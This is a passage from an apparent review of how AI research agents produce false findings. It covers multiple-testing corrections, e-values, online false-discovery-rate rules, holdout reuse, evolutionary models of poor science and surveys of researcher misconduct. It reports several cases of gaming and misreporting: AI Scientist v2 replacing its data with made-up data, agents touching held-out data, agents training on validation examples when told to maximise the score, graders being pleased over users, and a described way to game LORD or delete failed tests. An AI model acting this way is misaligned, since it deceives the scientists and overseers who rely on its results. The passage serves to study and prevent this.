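If an agent records k, the number of analyses it ran, readers can correct for it. With 200 analyses, for example, a reader can ask for a p-value below 0.00025 instead of 0.05. Software can also compare the draft with the log before the agent finishes. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a research agent with such checks built into its code. Over 36 runs, two thirds of the checks' rejections concerned the selection of results. Typically, the agent had run many analyses and its draft presented a non-significant one as a finding. Only one rejection concerned a number whose origin the checks could not confirm.

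A holdout can help even when k is unknown. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a logged search with a final holdout evaluation. The method the agent finally chooses is tested once on new data, however many methods it tried before. If the agent sees the result and tries again, the number of tests on the holdout also grows.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026) recommends publishing a record of every path the agent ran and the rule it used to choose among them, and treating any count as a lower bound. Even that record will miss analyses in other sessions. If a user starts ten separate runs on a false hypothesis, each may produce an accurate log showing one test. The chance that at least one run finds a significant result is 40%, and a journal that receives only that run's log will see a k of 1.

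## Statistical methods for testing that never stops

A Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but a research agent that runs for weeks has no fixed number. It can check an experiment's results as they arrive, stop the experiment when they look good, and start another right away. False positives then build up from checking each experiment repeatedly and from running one experiment after another. Statisticians have methods for controlling both sources of error, and these methods don't depend on the researcher's motives.

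### Looking at results as they arrive

Suppose a doctor is testing a drug that does nothing. The doctor recruits patients in equal batches, runs a significance test after each batch, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. With only one test, the false positive rate is 5%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated that it rises to about 8% with up to two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gave 37.6% with up to 100 tests.

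A hundred looks at the same growing data set are less likely to produce a false positive than a hundred independent tests, because each look shares most of its data with the one before. But the chance of a false positive keeps climbing towards 100% as the looks continue, so a doctor who could recruit patients for ever would eventually get a significant result from a useless drug. Real doctors run out of patients and money, but an agent that runs simulations can keep adding data for as long as someone pays for the computing.

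### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value measures evidence and lets researchers look at the data any number of times. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains it as the result of a bet. Someone stakes one unit on the null hypothesis being false, at odds that would be fair if the null were true, and the e-value is the money she ends up with. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) formally defines it as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

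In the trial with matched pairs of patients, each pair is a fair coin toss under the null hypothesis. A gambler who suspects that the new drug wins 60% of pairs can multiply her money by 1.2 whenever it wins and by 0.8 whenever it loses. With a fair coin, these multipliers average to 1, so she expects no profit. If her money grows to 20 units, either she was lucky or the coin is not fair.

Ville's inequality limits the chance that her money *ever* reaches 20 units in a fair game to at most 1 in 20. If many such gamblers played and more than 5% of them stopped with 20 units, their winnings alone would average more than one unit per gambler across the whole group, which a fair game does not allow. The researcher can therefore check after every patient, stop whenever she likes, and declare a discovery if the e-value reaches 20, while keeping her false-positive rate at or below 5%.

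This freedom means that the gambler needs stronger evidence. With 15 wins in 20 pairs, the result that gave a p-value of 4%, she has only about 5 units, and she would have only 13.7 even if she had known to bet on a 75% win rate. But unlike someone relying on an ordinary p-value, she can keep going. If the new drug really wins 60% of pairs, she reaches 20 units after about 150 pairs on average, while a conventional trial needs about 200 pairs for 80% power. She does have to guess the size of the effect well, because if she bets on 75% and the true rate is 60%, she will usually lose her money. A bad guess makes real effects harder to find, but it does not produce extra false positives.

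*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that uses e-values to limit false positives when AI agents test hypotheses. One agent designs a test of something the hypothesis implies, seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data. Another agent runs the test and reports a p-value, p. POPPER converts this to an e-value (in its worked example, 1 divided by 2√p) and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, which should limit false positives to 10%.

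The worked example asks whether the gene ZAP70 regulates an immune-system protein. The first test had a p-value of 1, which cut the total to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. The agent could not complete the third test, and the published final figure implies that this failure halved the total again. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.8, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

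To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets so that no hypothesis was true. POPPER wrongly accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the hypotheses in three sets. A version that combined the p-values with Fisher's method, a standard technique that does not account for optional stopping, wrongly accepted between 17% and 31%.

POPPER's error control relied on both the mathematics and a language model that checks whether each test follows from the hypothesis. Without that check, the error rates rose to 13%, 34% and 30%. When a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran the system, it accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one set. Today's models are far more capable than those in the experiment, but an e-value calculated from a wrong p-value is still wrong. The experiment also allowed at most five tests per hypothesis, so it provides little evidence about an agent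 that tests for weeks.

### Testing one hypothesis after another

E-values protect against false positives when a researcher keeps retesting one hypothesis, but not when the researcher keeps moving to new ones. In *Evidence-Gated Research*, Guo (2026) simulated a search that applied a valid e-value test to each of a series of proposed improvements, none of which was real. After 500 proposals, there was a 99.9% chance that the search had adopted at least one.

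An agent could avoid this by dividing a 5% error budget over an endless series of tests, for example by giving each test half as much as the last. The total never exceeds 5%, but the later tests get so little that they can hardly find anything. This is too strict for most research. A scientist who makes 100 discoveries can usually tolerate a few false ones, so it makes more sense to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared findings that are false.

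In 2008, Foster and Stine proposed the first method for doing this over an open-ended series, which they called alpha-investing after the Greek letter for the significance threshold. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) describes the rules. The researcher starts with a budget, say 0.05. A failed test at threshold α subtracts α/(1 − α) from it, and each discovery adds a fixed amount, say 0.05. At a threshold of 0.01, the starting budget covers four failures in a row but not a fifth, and one discovery adds enough for about five more tests. This works because each discovery lengthens the list of findings, and a longer list can contain more false ones without exceeding the permitted share.

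Alpha-investing controls a slightly different quantity, the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. Javanmard and Montanari designed two rules that control the false discovery rate itself. The simpler one, LOND, stands for "levels based on number of discoveries". The researcher first chooses a series of weights that add up to 1. A convenient choice for test number i is 6/(π²i²). The threshold for that test is

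0.05 × weight × (number of discoveries so far + 1)

The table shows the thresholds this gives.

| Test | No earlier discoveries | One earlier discovery | Five earlier discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | – | – |
| 2nd | 0.0076 | 0.015 | – |
| 10th | 0.00030 | 0.00061 | 0.0018 |
| 100th | 0.0000030 | 0.0000061 | 0.000018 |

An agent that has found nothing in nine tests needs a p-value of 0.0003 or less to claim a discovery on the tenth. Each discovery raises every later threshold, but after a long search without one, a discovery becomes very hard to make. These weights shrink quickly, and weights that shrink more slowly make the early thresholds stricter.

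The other rule, LORD ("levels based on recent discovery"), returns to the top of the series after each discovery. With the same weights, an agent that makes a discovery on its ninth test gets a threshold of 0.030 on the tenth. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) introduced a rule of the same name that wastes less of the budget. LORD counts every test against the budget, since any null hypothesis might be true. SAFFRON estimates how much of the budget has been used on true null hypotheses by counting large p-values, which are common when there is no effect and rare when there is one. With the usual settings, a test with a p-value below 0.5 uses none of the budget.

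The best method depends on what share of the agent's hypotheses are true. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, simulated 1,000 tests in a row. SAFFRON found more real effects than an improved version of LORD when more than about 5% of the hypotheses were true. When only 1% were true, uncorrected testing at 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 65%, while the corrected methods all kept it below 5%. An agent that tests everything it can think of may be closer to the 1% case.

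### Tests that share data

The standard proofs that LORD and SAFFRON control the false discovery rate assume independent p-values, as does the proof for the simplest case of LOND. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) relaxes this assumption for some mild kinds of dependence, but an agent that tests 500 hypotheses on one dataset can produce p-values with much more complicated dependence. LOND still controls the false discovery rate under any dependence if the researcher divides the threshold for test i by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i, which reduces the tenth threshold to about a third of its original value.

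Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, showed that e-values make this penalty unnecessary. Their method, e-LOND, uses LOND's original thresholds and declares a discovery when the e-value is at least 1 divided by the threshold. Suppose a test makes a false discovery after D earlier discoveries. The final list has at least D + 1 entries, so this one accounts for at most 1/(D + 1) of it. Its e-value must have been at least 1/(0.05 × weight × (D + 1)), so its share of the list is at most 0.05 × weight × its e-value. Since the e-value averages at most 1, the average share is at most 0.05 × weight. The weights add up to 1, so false discoveries make up at most 5% of the list on average. This holds however the tests relate to one another.

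*e-GAI* (2025) develops e-value versions of LORD and SAFFRON. In one of Guo's simulations, 5% of 500 proposals were real improvements. The new versions detected 89% of those improvements, while e-LOND detected 62%.

An agent could satisfy LORD's rule even if every new discovery it reported were false. Suppose it alternates between hypotheses already known to be true and new ones that are all false. Each known truth passes easily and resets the threshold to 0.030 for the next new hypothesis, so about 3% of the new hypotheses pass. About 97% of all the agent's discoveries are then true, which is well within the rule, but all the new ones are false. Readers need to know the false discovery rate among the new claims, so the agent should not earn any budget by testing established facts.

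### How a holdout wears out

E-LOND allows any dependence between tests, but each e-value must still be valid. An e-value isn't valid if the agent chose the hypothesis by looking at the data used to test it. Guo simulated a search that made 64 variants of a useless change, picked the one that looked best and tested it on the same data. The chosen variant passed 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.05% for one fixed in advance. Testing the chosen variant on fresh data lowered the rate to 0.06%.

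Fresh data are often unavailable, so machine-learning researchers use one holdout many times. Correcting for the number of tests does not fully account for the risk, because an agent can use earlier scores to build later submissions. Suppose a holdout has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers were set by coin toss, so no method has a true accuracy above 50%. An agent submits 401 sets of random guesses and sees each score. It reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answers each question by majority vote among the sets. The combined answers will score about 69% on the holdout but about 50% on fresh data. A Bonferroni correction for 401 tests would require a score of about 56%, so this worthless method would pass easily.

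In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout that prevents this by limiting how much information it reveals. Software compares a method's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, and the agent learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts the query against a fixed limit. In the example above, the agent would nearly always get its training score, which is useless for the majority vote.

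The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed in the same year for competition leaderboards, releases a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter version that tells the agent only whether it has improved on its best result. If an agent makes 50 submissions, there are about 14 million possible sequences of replies up to a seventh improvement, but the margin of error grows very slowly with the number of sequences. With 5,000 validation examples, it rises from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

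Bertran and colleagues tried this on research agents running Claude Opus, with eight machine-learning datasets. Agents that got only the yes-or-no reply did as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The full scores did little harm either, since the agents' validation scores stayed close to their scores on unseen data over several hundred attempts per task. The researchers think this is because successful methods are mostly combinations of familiar choices. A fresh agent could usually match a method's performance from a 32-token description (a token is a word or part of a word).

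The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was then more than 10% better than the score on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. The researchers checked whether a fresh agent could match each score when given only a short description of the method. This check caught all 38 cases and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. It would be hard to run with human researchers because they can't forget what they have seen.

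Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, found more errors in a loop that kept only changes that raised its score. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a classification program, and every change was scored on the same evaluation data. The table gives totals over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples. REUSE, the researchers' own method, shows the model only which change was accepted, if any, and corrects for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred.

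| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted changes | False improvements | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-scoring change | about 390 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Bonferroni correction | about 40 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | about 95 | 0 | 7.0 points |

The false improvements did little damage to the final program, which gained as much under the crude rule as under REUSE. They matter more if the agent writes a paper, because almost a fifth of the changes it would list as improvements did nothing or made the program worse. REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni depends on having little data. With 10,000 examples, the Bonferroni rule gained 6.9 points and REUSE 7.2.

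### Opening the holdout once

The simplest way to protect a holdout is to leave it unused until the search is over. Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, did this in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*. He asked a coding agent to improve a method for combining 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The agent was allowed to edit one script, but not the program that scored every version on data up to 2016. A log recorded every attempt, including failures. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished, so no file containing them existed while the agent worked.

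Three separate searches ran 661 experiments in total. The table shows how much the winning method from each search reduced the typical forecast error, compared with averaging the forecasts.

| Search | Experiments | Change in error, search data | Change in error, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | −14% | −6% |
| 2 | 228 | −49% | −19% |
| 3 | 201 | −19% | +9% |

All three methods looked like clear successes on the search data but did worse on the holdout, where the third was worse than a plain average. The holdout has only 36 quarters, including the pandemic, and none of the differences on it is statistically significant, so even the second method's success is uncertain. Shin also warns that a language model may contain information from its training about how the economy developed after 2016, which no file permission can prevent.

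The log also showed that all three searches drifted away from tuning the original method as improvements became harder to find. The final scores would not have revealed this. Shin had instructed the agent not to combine the original method with others, but had also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled.

An earlier version of *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* recommends cutting off internet access during a search, because an agent could otherwise download the holdout data. This precaution is reasonable, since all nine agents in *Into the Unknown* used held-out data at least once during development.

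### Keeping the record honest

All of these rules fail if any tests go unrecorded. Under LOND, the first test gets a threshold of 0.030, so an agent that deletes each failure and calls the next attempt its first has a 95% chance of a false discovery within 100 attempts. The software that runs the experiments therefore has to keep the log where the agent cannot edit it. The log should also cover every session that uses the same data; otherwise a user can get a fresh error budget by starting a new session.

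Technology companies are already well placed to do this. Robertson and colleagues note that many of them run tens of thousands of experiments a year on their websites, through platforms that handle the testing. A university scientist usually has no such platform, and nobody else knows how many analyses she tried. Research agents could work more like the company experiments, because all their tests can go through one program. For shared scientific databases, Javanmard and Montanari describe a proposal in which the database's managers control the error rate and each new test requires additional samples.

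The p-values also have to be valid, though small flaws do limited harm. Robertson and colleagues show that if false hypotheses produce small p-values 10% more often than they should, the limit on the false discovery rate rises from 5% to 5.5%. But if an agent runs 20 analyses of each hypothesis and enters only the smallest p-value, small p-values can be up to 20 times as common as they should be, and the limit rises to 100%.

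Honest mistakes can be almost as bad. In one of Guo's simulations, the analysis treated closely related measurements as independent, like counting ten readings from one patient as ten patients. A change with no real benefit then passed 73% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the analysis grouped the related measurements correctly.

Specification gaming can also occur when a test is statistically valid but measures the wrong thing. In another of Guo's simulations, some changes improved performance on the development data but reduced it on a second set that also mattered. A search that applied e-LOND to the development data alone controlled its errors there, yet 62% of the changes it adopted failed to improve performance on both sets.

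No correction helps if the data are false. Logging software can stop an agent from inventing p-values by computing them all itself. But in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced the data it was given with data it had made up, and LOND would process a p-value computed from made-up data like any other.

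## Evolutionary models of how poor methods spread

Statistical corrections take a researcher's methods as given, but methods also spread as students copy their supervisors and laboratories copy successful rivals. The methods that yield the most papers may spread fastest. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argued that this process can ruin a field even if everyone in it is honest. Like natural selection in biology, it requires only that methods vary, that the differences affect who succeeds, and that successors inherit the methods.

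### A hundred laboratories competing to publish

Smaldino and McElreath tested the argument with a simulation of 100 laboratories. Each lab has three traits: power, the chance that its methods detect a true effect; effort, the care it takes to avoid false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100; and replication rate, the share of its studies that repeat published findings. All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, and one in ten new hypotheses is true.

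Effort takes time. In each round, a lab with effort e starts a study with probability

1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

and its false-positive rate is

power / (1 + (1 − power) × e)

In the model, journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten more, and the one with the most publication credit founds a new lab, which inherits its traits. Each trait that is free to evolve has a 1% chance of a small random change at that point.

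The table gives the output these rules imply for labs with a power of 0.8 that test only new hypotheses.

| Effort | Studies per 100 rounds | False-positive rate | Papers | True findings among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 8.0 |

The most careless lab publishes almost nine times as much as the careful one, although it starts only 1.6 times as many studies. Most of its advantage comes from false positives. Eight of its 68 papers report true findings, and readers can't tell which. It still publishes more true findings than the careful lab, because effort in this model doesn't help a lab detect real effects.

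Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the simulation 50 times for a million rounds. When only power could evolve, labs ended up declaring every hypothesis true, which no real lab could get away with. With power fixed at 0.8 and effort free to evolve, effort fell and false findings came to dominate the literature.

### Why replication did not help

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort collapsed even when labs were punished for findings that failed to replicate. Each failure lost a lab as much credit as 100 new papers earn. Labs could always publish replications, for half the credit of a new finding. When half of each lab's studies had to be replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

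They explained this with a simpler version of the model that had no evolution and only two kinds of lab, careful ones with an effort of 75 and careless ones with an effort of 15. With enough replication, the average careful lab earned more than the average careless one, but the highest earners were careless labs that nobody had caught. In the full model, new labs descend from the top lab in a sample of ten, so the methods of lucky careless labs keep spreading.

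Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description. The programmer avoided the original code, and the original authors joined only later. Four of the five results figures matched, all except the one for the experiment in which labs' replication rates could evolve. The 2016 paper had reported a slow rise to about 8%, but in the new version the rate climbed to nearly 100% after about 730,000 rounds and then fell.

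The cause was a bug that made the original program always use the initial replication rate, so a lab's own rate had no effect on what it did. In the corrected model, replication earns far more credit at first. A careful lab's study of a new hypothesis has a 12.5% chance of a publishable result, so it earns 0.125 credits on average, while a replication earns 0.5 whatever it finds. Labs therefore switch to replications and do them carelessly. Once effort reaches its minimum, a study of a new hypothesis earns an average of 0.68 credits before penalties, and labs go back to new hypotheses. Effort collapses in both versions, so the original conclusion holds. The bug did not affect the experiments with fixed replication rates.

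Rerunning the original program would have reproduced the bug along with the results, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught it. This matters because much automated checking consists of rerunning an author's code. A research agent could instead rebuild a program from its written description, which is slow work for a person.

### Whether it happened in human science

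The simulation shows that publication pressure can degrade methods without any dishonesty or deliberate strategy, but not that this has actually happened. For evidence of that, Smaldino and McElreath turned to 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. The average power to detect a small effect (a difference between groups of a fifth of a standard deviation) was 24%, with no sign of improvement despite repeated, widely cited complaints about low power.

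This record supports the model less than it seems to, because the model predicts that methods get worse, whereas power stayed flat. Power could also have stayed flat because researchers misunderstand it, or because they understand it but choose small samples anyway because they are quick. Smaldino and McElreath think the truth is probably a mixture.

The model's timescale is also unrealistic if taken literally. A lab lives for about 100 rounds, so a million rounds is 10,000 lifetimes, or 300,000 years if a real lab lasts 30. Real scientists can copy a successful colleague in mid-career and change their methods by more than a tiny step, which should make change much faster. Still, the model predicts only the direction in which a field will move and is almost no guide to how fast.

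Other models make the decline look less inevitable. In *The natural selection of good science* (2021), Stewart and Plotkin let labs spend effort on theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Competition can then favour careful work, even without replication. Part of the reason is that careless labs gain less when fewer false hypotheses are available to produce false positives. Under the 2016 formulas, the careless lab's lead in publications shrinks from almost nine times to less than three if half of new hypotheses are true instead of a tenth. This is less reassuring for agents that test every idea they can generate, because they don't use theory to filter out unlikely hypotheses.

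*Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) kept the pressure to publish in its model but changed how labs were funded. Its most practical proposal was a funding lottery open only to labs whose false-positive rate is below a threshold. This kept false discoveries low, especially when journals also published more negative results and reviewed papers better. Without funding tied to rigour, these journal reforms still reduced false discoveries in the literature but were less likely to improve labs' methods.

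The lottery's entry rule is hard to apply to human labs because a funder can't easily observe their false-positive rates. It would be much easier to apply to agents, whose false-positive rates an auditor can estimate by testing them on shuffled data.

Recent evidence challenges the idea that science selects for output, which implies that researchers should be producing more. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, examined the records of more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five science, engineering and health fields. Between the cohorts of the late 1990s and those of the early 2010s, the number of papers in a researcher's first ten years rose by 22% to 46%, but the number of authors per paper rose by 39% to 62%. After dividing the credit for each paper among its co-authors, Leibel found no robust increase in output in any field and a decline in the life sciences.

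Longer CVs are therefore poor evidence that scientists are cutting corners. But they don't refute the selection argument, because joining more teams is itself a way to get ahead when scientists are judged on paper counts. Leibel also left out the social sciences, where most of the evidence on low statistical power comes from, and publication records don't measure how much care went into a paper. Agents don't need co-authors to lengthen a publication list, because their users can run them more often.

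### Selection among research agents

Agents meet Darwin's conditions in several ways, though some meet them only in part.

| Process | What varies | What decides success | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts at the same task | The reward | The adjusted model |
| Keeping the best of many runs | Runs of one agent | A score, or the user's judgement | Nothing, unless the run becomes training data or a template |
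| Automated search over agent designs | Prompts, tools and code | A benchmark score | The winning design |
| Users choosing tools | Competing agents | Apparent success | Custom, and imitation by rival developers |

Keeping only the best of fifty runs does damage once, but it doesn't make the agent worse, because nothing passes from the winning run to later ones. The effect can build up if the developer trains the next model on winning runs. Selection also continues after release. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a customer who gives the next job to whichever instance of a model completed the last one.

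Reinforcement learning is the closest match to the simulated laboratories. In the replicator equation from biology, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its success exceeds the average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some standard learning rules turn into this equation as their steps become very small. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a similar equation for ordinary gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards higher reward. In that version, a rare strategy spreads more slowly than it would in a biological population.

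Penalties may work better on agents than on the simulated labs, because the replicator equation compares each strategy with the average. Severe punishment failed in the simulation because careless labs that got lucky reached the very top and founded the next generation, even when careful labs did better on average. If training follows average reward, a large enough penalty for detected errors could make carelessness a losing strategy even when some of it goes undetected. A user who keeps only the best of fifty papers again favors careless work that got lucky.

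A habit can also spread without earning any reward of its own. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is correlated with success. The experiment rewarded a model only for the quality of its actions, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The equation closely tracked that trait's rise. Similarly, if an agent's successful papers happen to be written more confidently than its failures, training could make all its papers more confident. The experiment also showed that training cannot spread a trait that appears in none of the model's attempts, which is a reason to look for bad habits before training begins.

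### What training has been found to select

Unlike the simulated labs, a trained model may acquire something that works like a motive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved from early to late in a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Later versions were more inclined to follow the grader's preference. A research agent with this tendency would write whatever it believed an automated reviewer would score highly, much like a scientist who has learned what a journal tends to accept.

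The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project on one model, so it suggests that the tendency depends on the model or its training, but it doesn't show which feature of either matters.

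Variety in training tasks may be one pressure that favours reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what earns reward. For example, pleasing the grader is useful in both chemistry and economics problems, unlike a trick that works only in chemistry. *Physics of RL* reaches the same prediction from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts very rare. A general-purpose research agent needs varied training, so developers can't avoid this pressure just by narrowing the tasks.

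The most direct evidence on research habits comes from an agent trained to investigate other AI models for hidden bad behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded the agent either for how concerning its investigation looked or for detecting a behaviour they had planted, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations of the same target, and used targets with nothing to find for half of the training. In the terms of the 2016 simulation, they had started to give credit for correct negative results. The agent's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%, and its audits became better than those of a much larger model.

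This happens much faster than in universities, where a student may need a decade or more to train, win a post and start a lab. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, scored the result on safety benchmarks and tried to improve on it. Counting only the training time, one agent could run 10,000 such cycles in seven months, and a hundred agents could run them in about two days.

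Speed helps good methods spread too. The best methods in that experiment also worked on a held-out benchmark and on larger models, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Selecting on a score produced real improvements in this case, where public benchmarks already measured the failures fairly well.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

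In the 2016 model, journals never change how they judge papers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets reviewers adapt as well. Authors choose between research designed to be accepted and exploratory research, which takes more effort to produce. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick judgement based on superficial signs of quality. In each group, the more rewarding choice spreads.

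Liu and colleagues chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real conference. An accepted paper adds 1 to its author's payoff. Doing acceptance-oriented work subtracts 0.1, and doing exploratory work subtracts 0.2. The table gives the chance of acceptance for each kind of work, with the author's average net payoff in brackets.

| | Careful review | Quick review |
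|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented work | 45% (0.35) | 65% (0.55) |
| Exploratory work | 65% (0.45) | 45% (0.25) |

Exploratory work pays better if all review is careful, but acceptance-oriented work overtakes it once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. Reviewers face a similar tipping point. Acceptance-oriented work adds to their load, and once more than half of authors produce it, quick review pays better. The community therefore has two stable states. In one, authors explore and reviewers check carefully, and in the other, authors write for acceptance and reviewers skim. Both states accept 65% of submissions, so publication counts look identical. If an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the second state produces 40% less value. (If it is worth more than an exploratory paper, the second state is the better one, so the harm depends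 on this assumption.)

Partial reform can fail because authors and reviewers each respond sensibly to what the other group does. Suppose all reviewers skim, and a conference pays for careful audits of half of all submissions. Both kinds of paper then have a 55% chance of acceptance, so authors keep avoiding exploratory work, which takes more effort. Exploratory work becomes the better choice only when audits cover more than 75% of submissions. Paying reviewers for care also works if the reward is large enough. The payments can be temporary if they last until the community has passed the tipping point. In one example, 80% of authors and reviewers started with the bad habits, and the payments had to last for 43 units of model time. When they stopped earlier, the community returned to those habits.

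AI agents could change this game by making authors adapt faster. Of the starting points that Liu and colleagues tried, 32% led to the good state when authors and reviewers adapted at the same speed, compared with 27% when reviewers adapted at a quarter of that speed.

Higher output does more damage, because if acceptance-oriented authors can submit two papers for every exploratory one, they earn 0.70 against 0.45 for exploratory authors, even when every review is careful. The good state is then no longer stable, so careful review alone can't protect exploratory work. AI could also make careful checking take less time, so that a flood of papers would be less likely to lead to quick review, but submitting twice as many papers would still be an advantage.

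## Surveys of scientists and records of what misconduct costs them

Poor methods can spread without any intent to cheat, but some scientists cheat deliberately. Surveys are the simplest way to estimate how many. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, pooled seven surveys of scientists' own conduct. About 2% of respondents admitted they had fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once. In twelve surveys that asked about colleagues, 14% knew of someone who had.

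John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, surveyed American psychologists anonymously about ten practices and told some of them that truthful answers would increase a donation to a charity they chose. An algorithm scored truthfulness by comparing people's answers with everyone's guesses about how common each practice was. The incentive barely changed admissions of practices that psychologists find acceptable, such as leaving some measured outcomes out of a paper (63% without it, 67% with it). Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, but so few people admitted to this that the rise could be due to chance.

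Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, surveyed researchers across the Netherlands. They asked about fabrication and falsification with randomised response, which uses a random event to conceal each person's true answer. In one version of the method, respondents toss a coin in private, mark "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A single "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person committed the misconduct, but if 54% of all answers are "yes", about 8% of those who had to answer truthfully must have committed it.

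Two newer surveys asked only about questionable practices. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) covered Denmark and four other countries, and *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity* (Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa, 2026) covered Portugal.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Admitted fabricating or falsifying data | Admitted questionable practices |
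|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanelli | Seven pooled surveys | 24% to 64% | 2%, ever | Up to 34%, depending on the practice |
| John and colleagues | 2,155 US psychologists | 36% | 0.6%, or 1.7% with the incentive | 91%, or 94% with the incentive, at least one of ten |
| Gopalakrishna and colleagues | 6,813 in the Netherlands | 21% | 8.3%, in three years | 51%, at least one of 11 frequently |
| Schneider and colleagues | 3,402 in Denmark, 1,307 elsewhere | 22% and 4% | – | About 90%, at least one in recent papers |
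| Entradas and colleagues | 1,573 in Portugal | 17% | – | About 91%, at least one of 12 |

The figures around 90% mean that nearly everyone has done at least one of these things, not that they do them routinely. When Schneider and colleagues accounted for how often people used each practice, the rates were about a third as high. The lists also mix serious acts with minor ones. The Portuguese list includes both doing research without ethical approval and citing a paper without checking the original source.

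Survey figures for misconduct depend heavily on wording. *Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty* describes a survey of 70 academics in eastern Uganda. Only one said yes when asked outright about falsifying data, but the count rose to 14 when the researchers included specific acts, such as changing data or deciding what to exclude after seeing the effect on the results.

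### Which way the answers err

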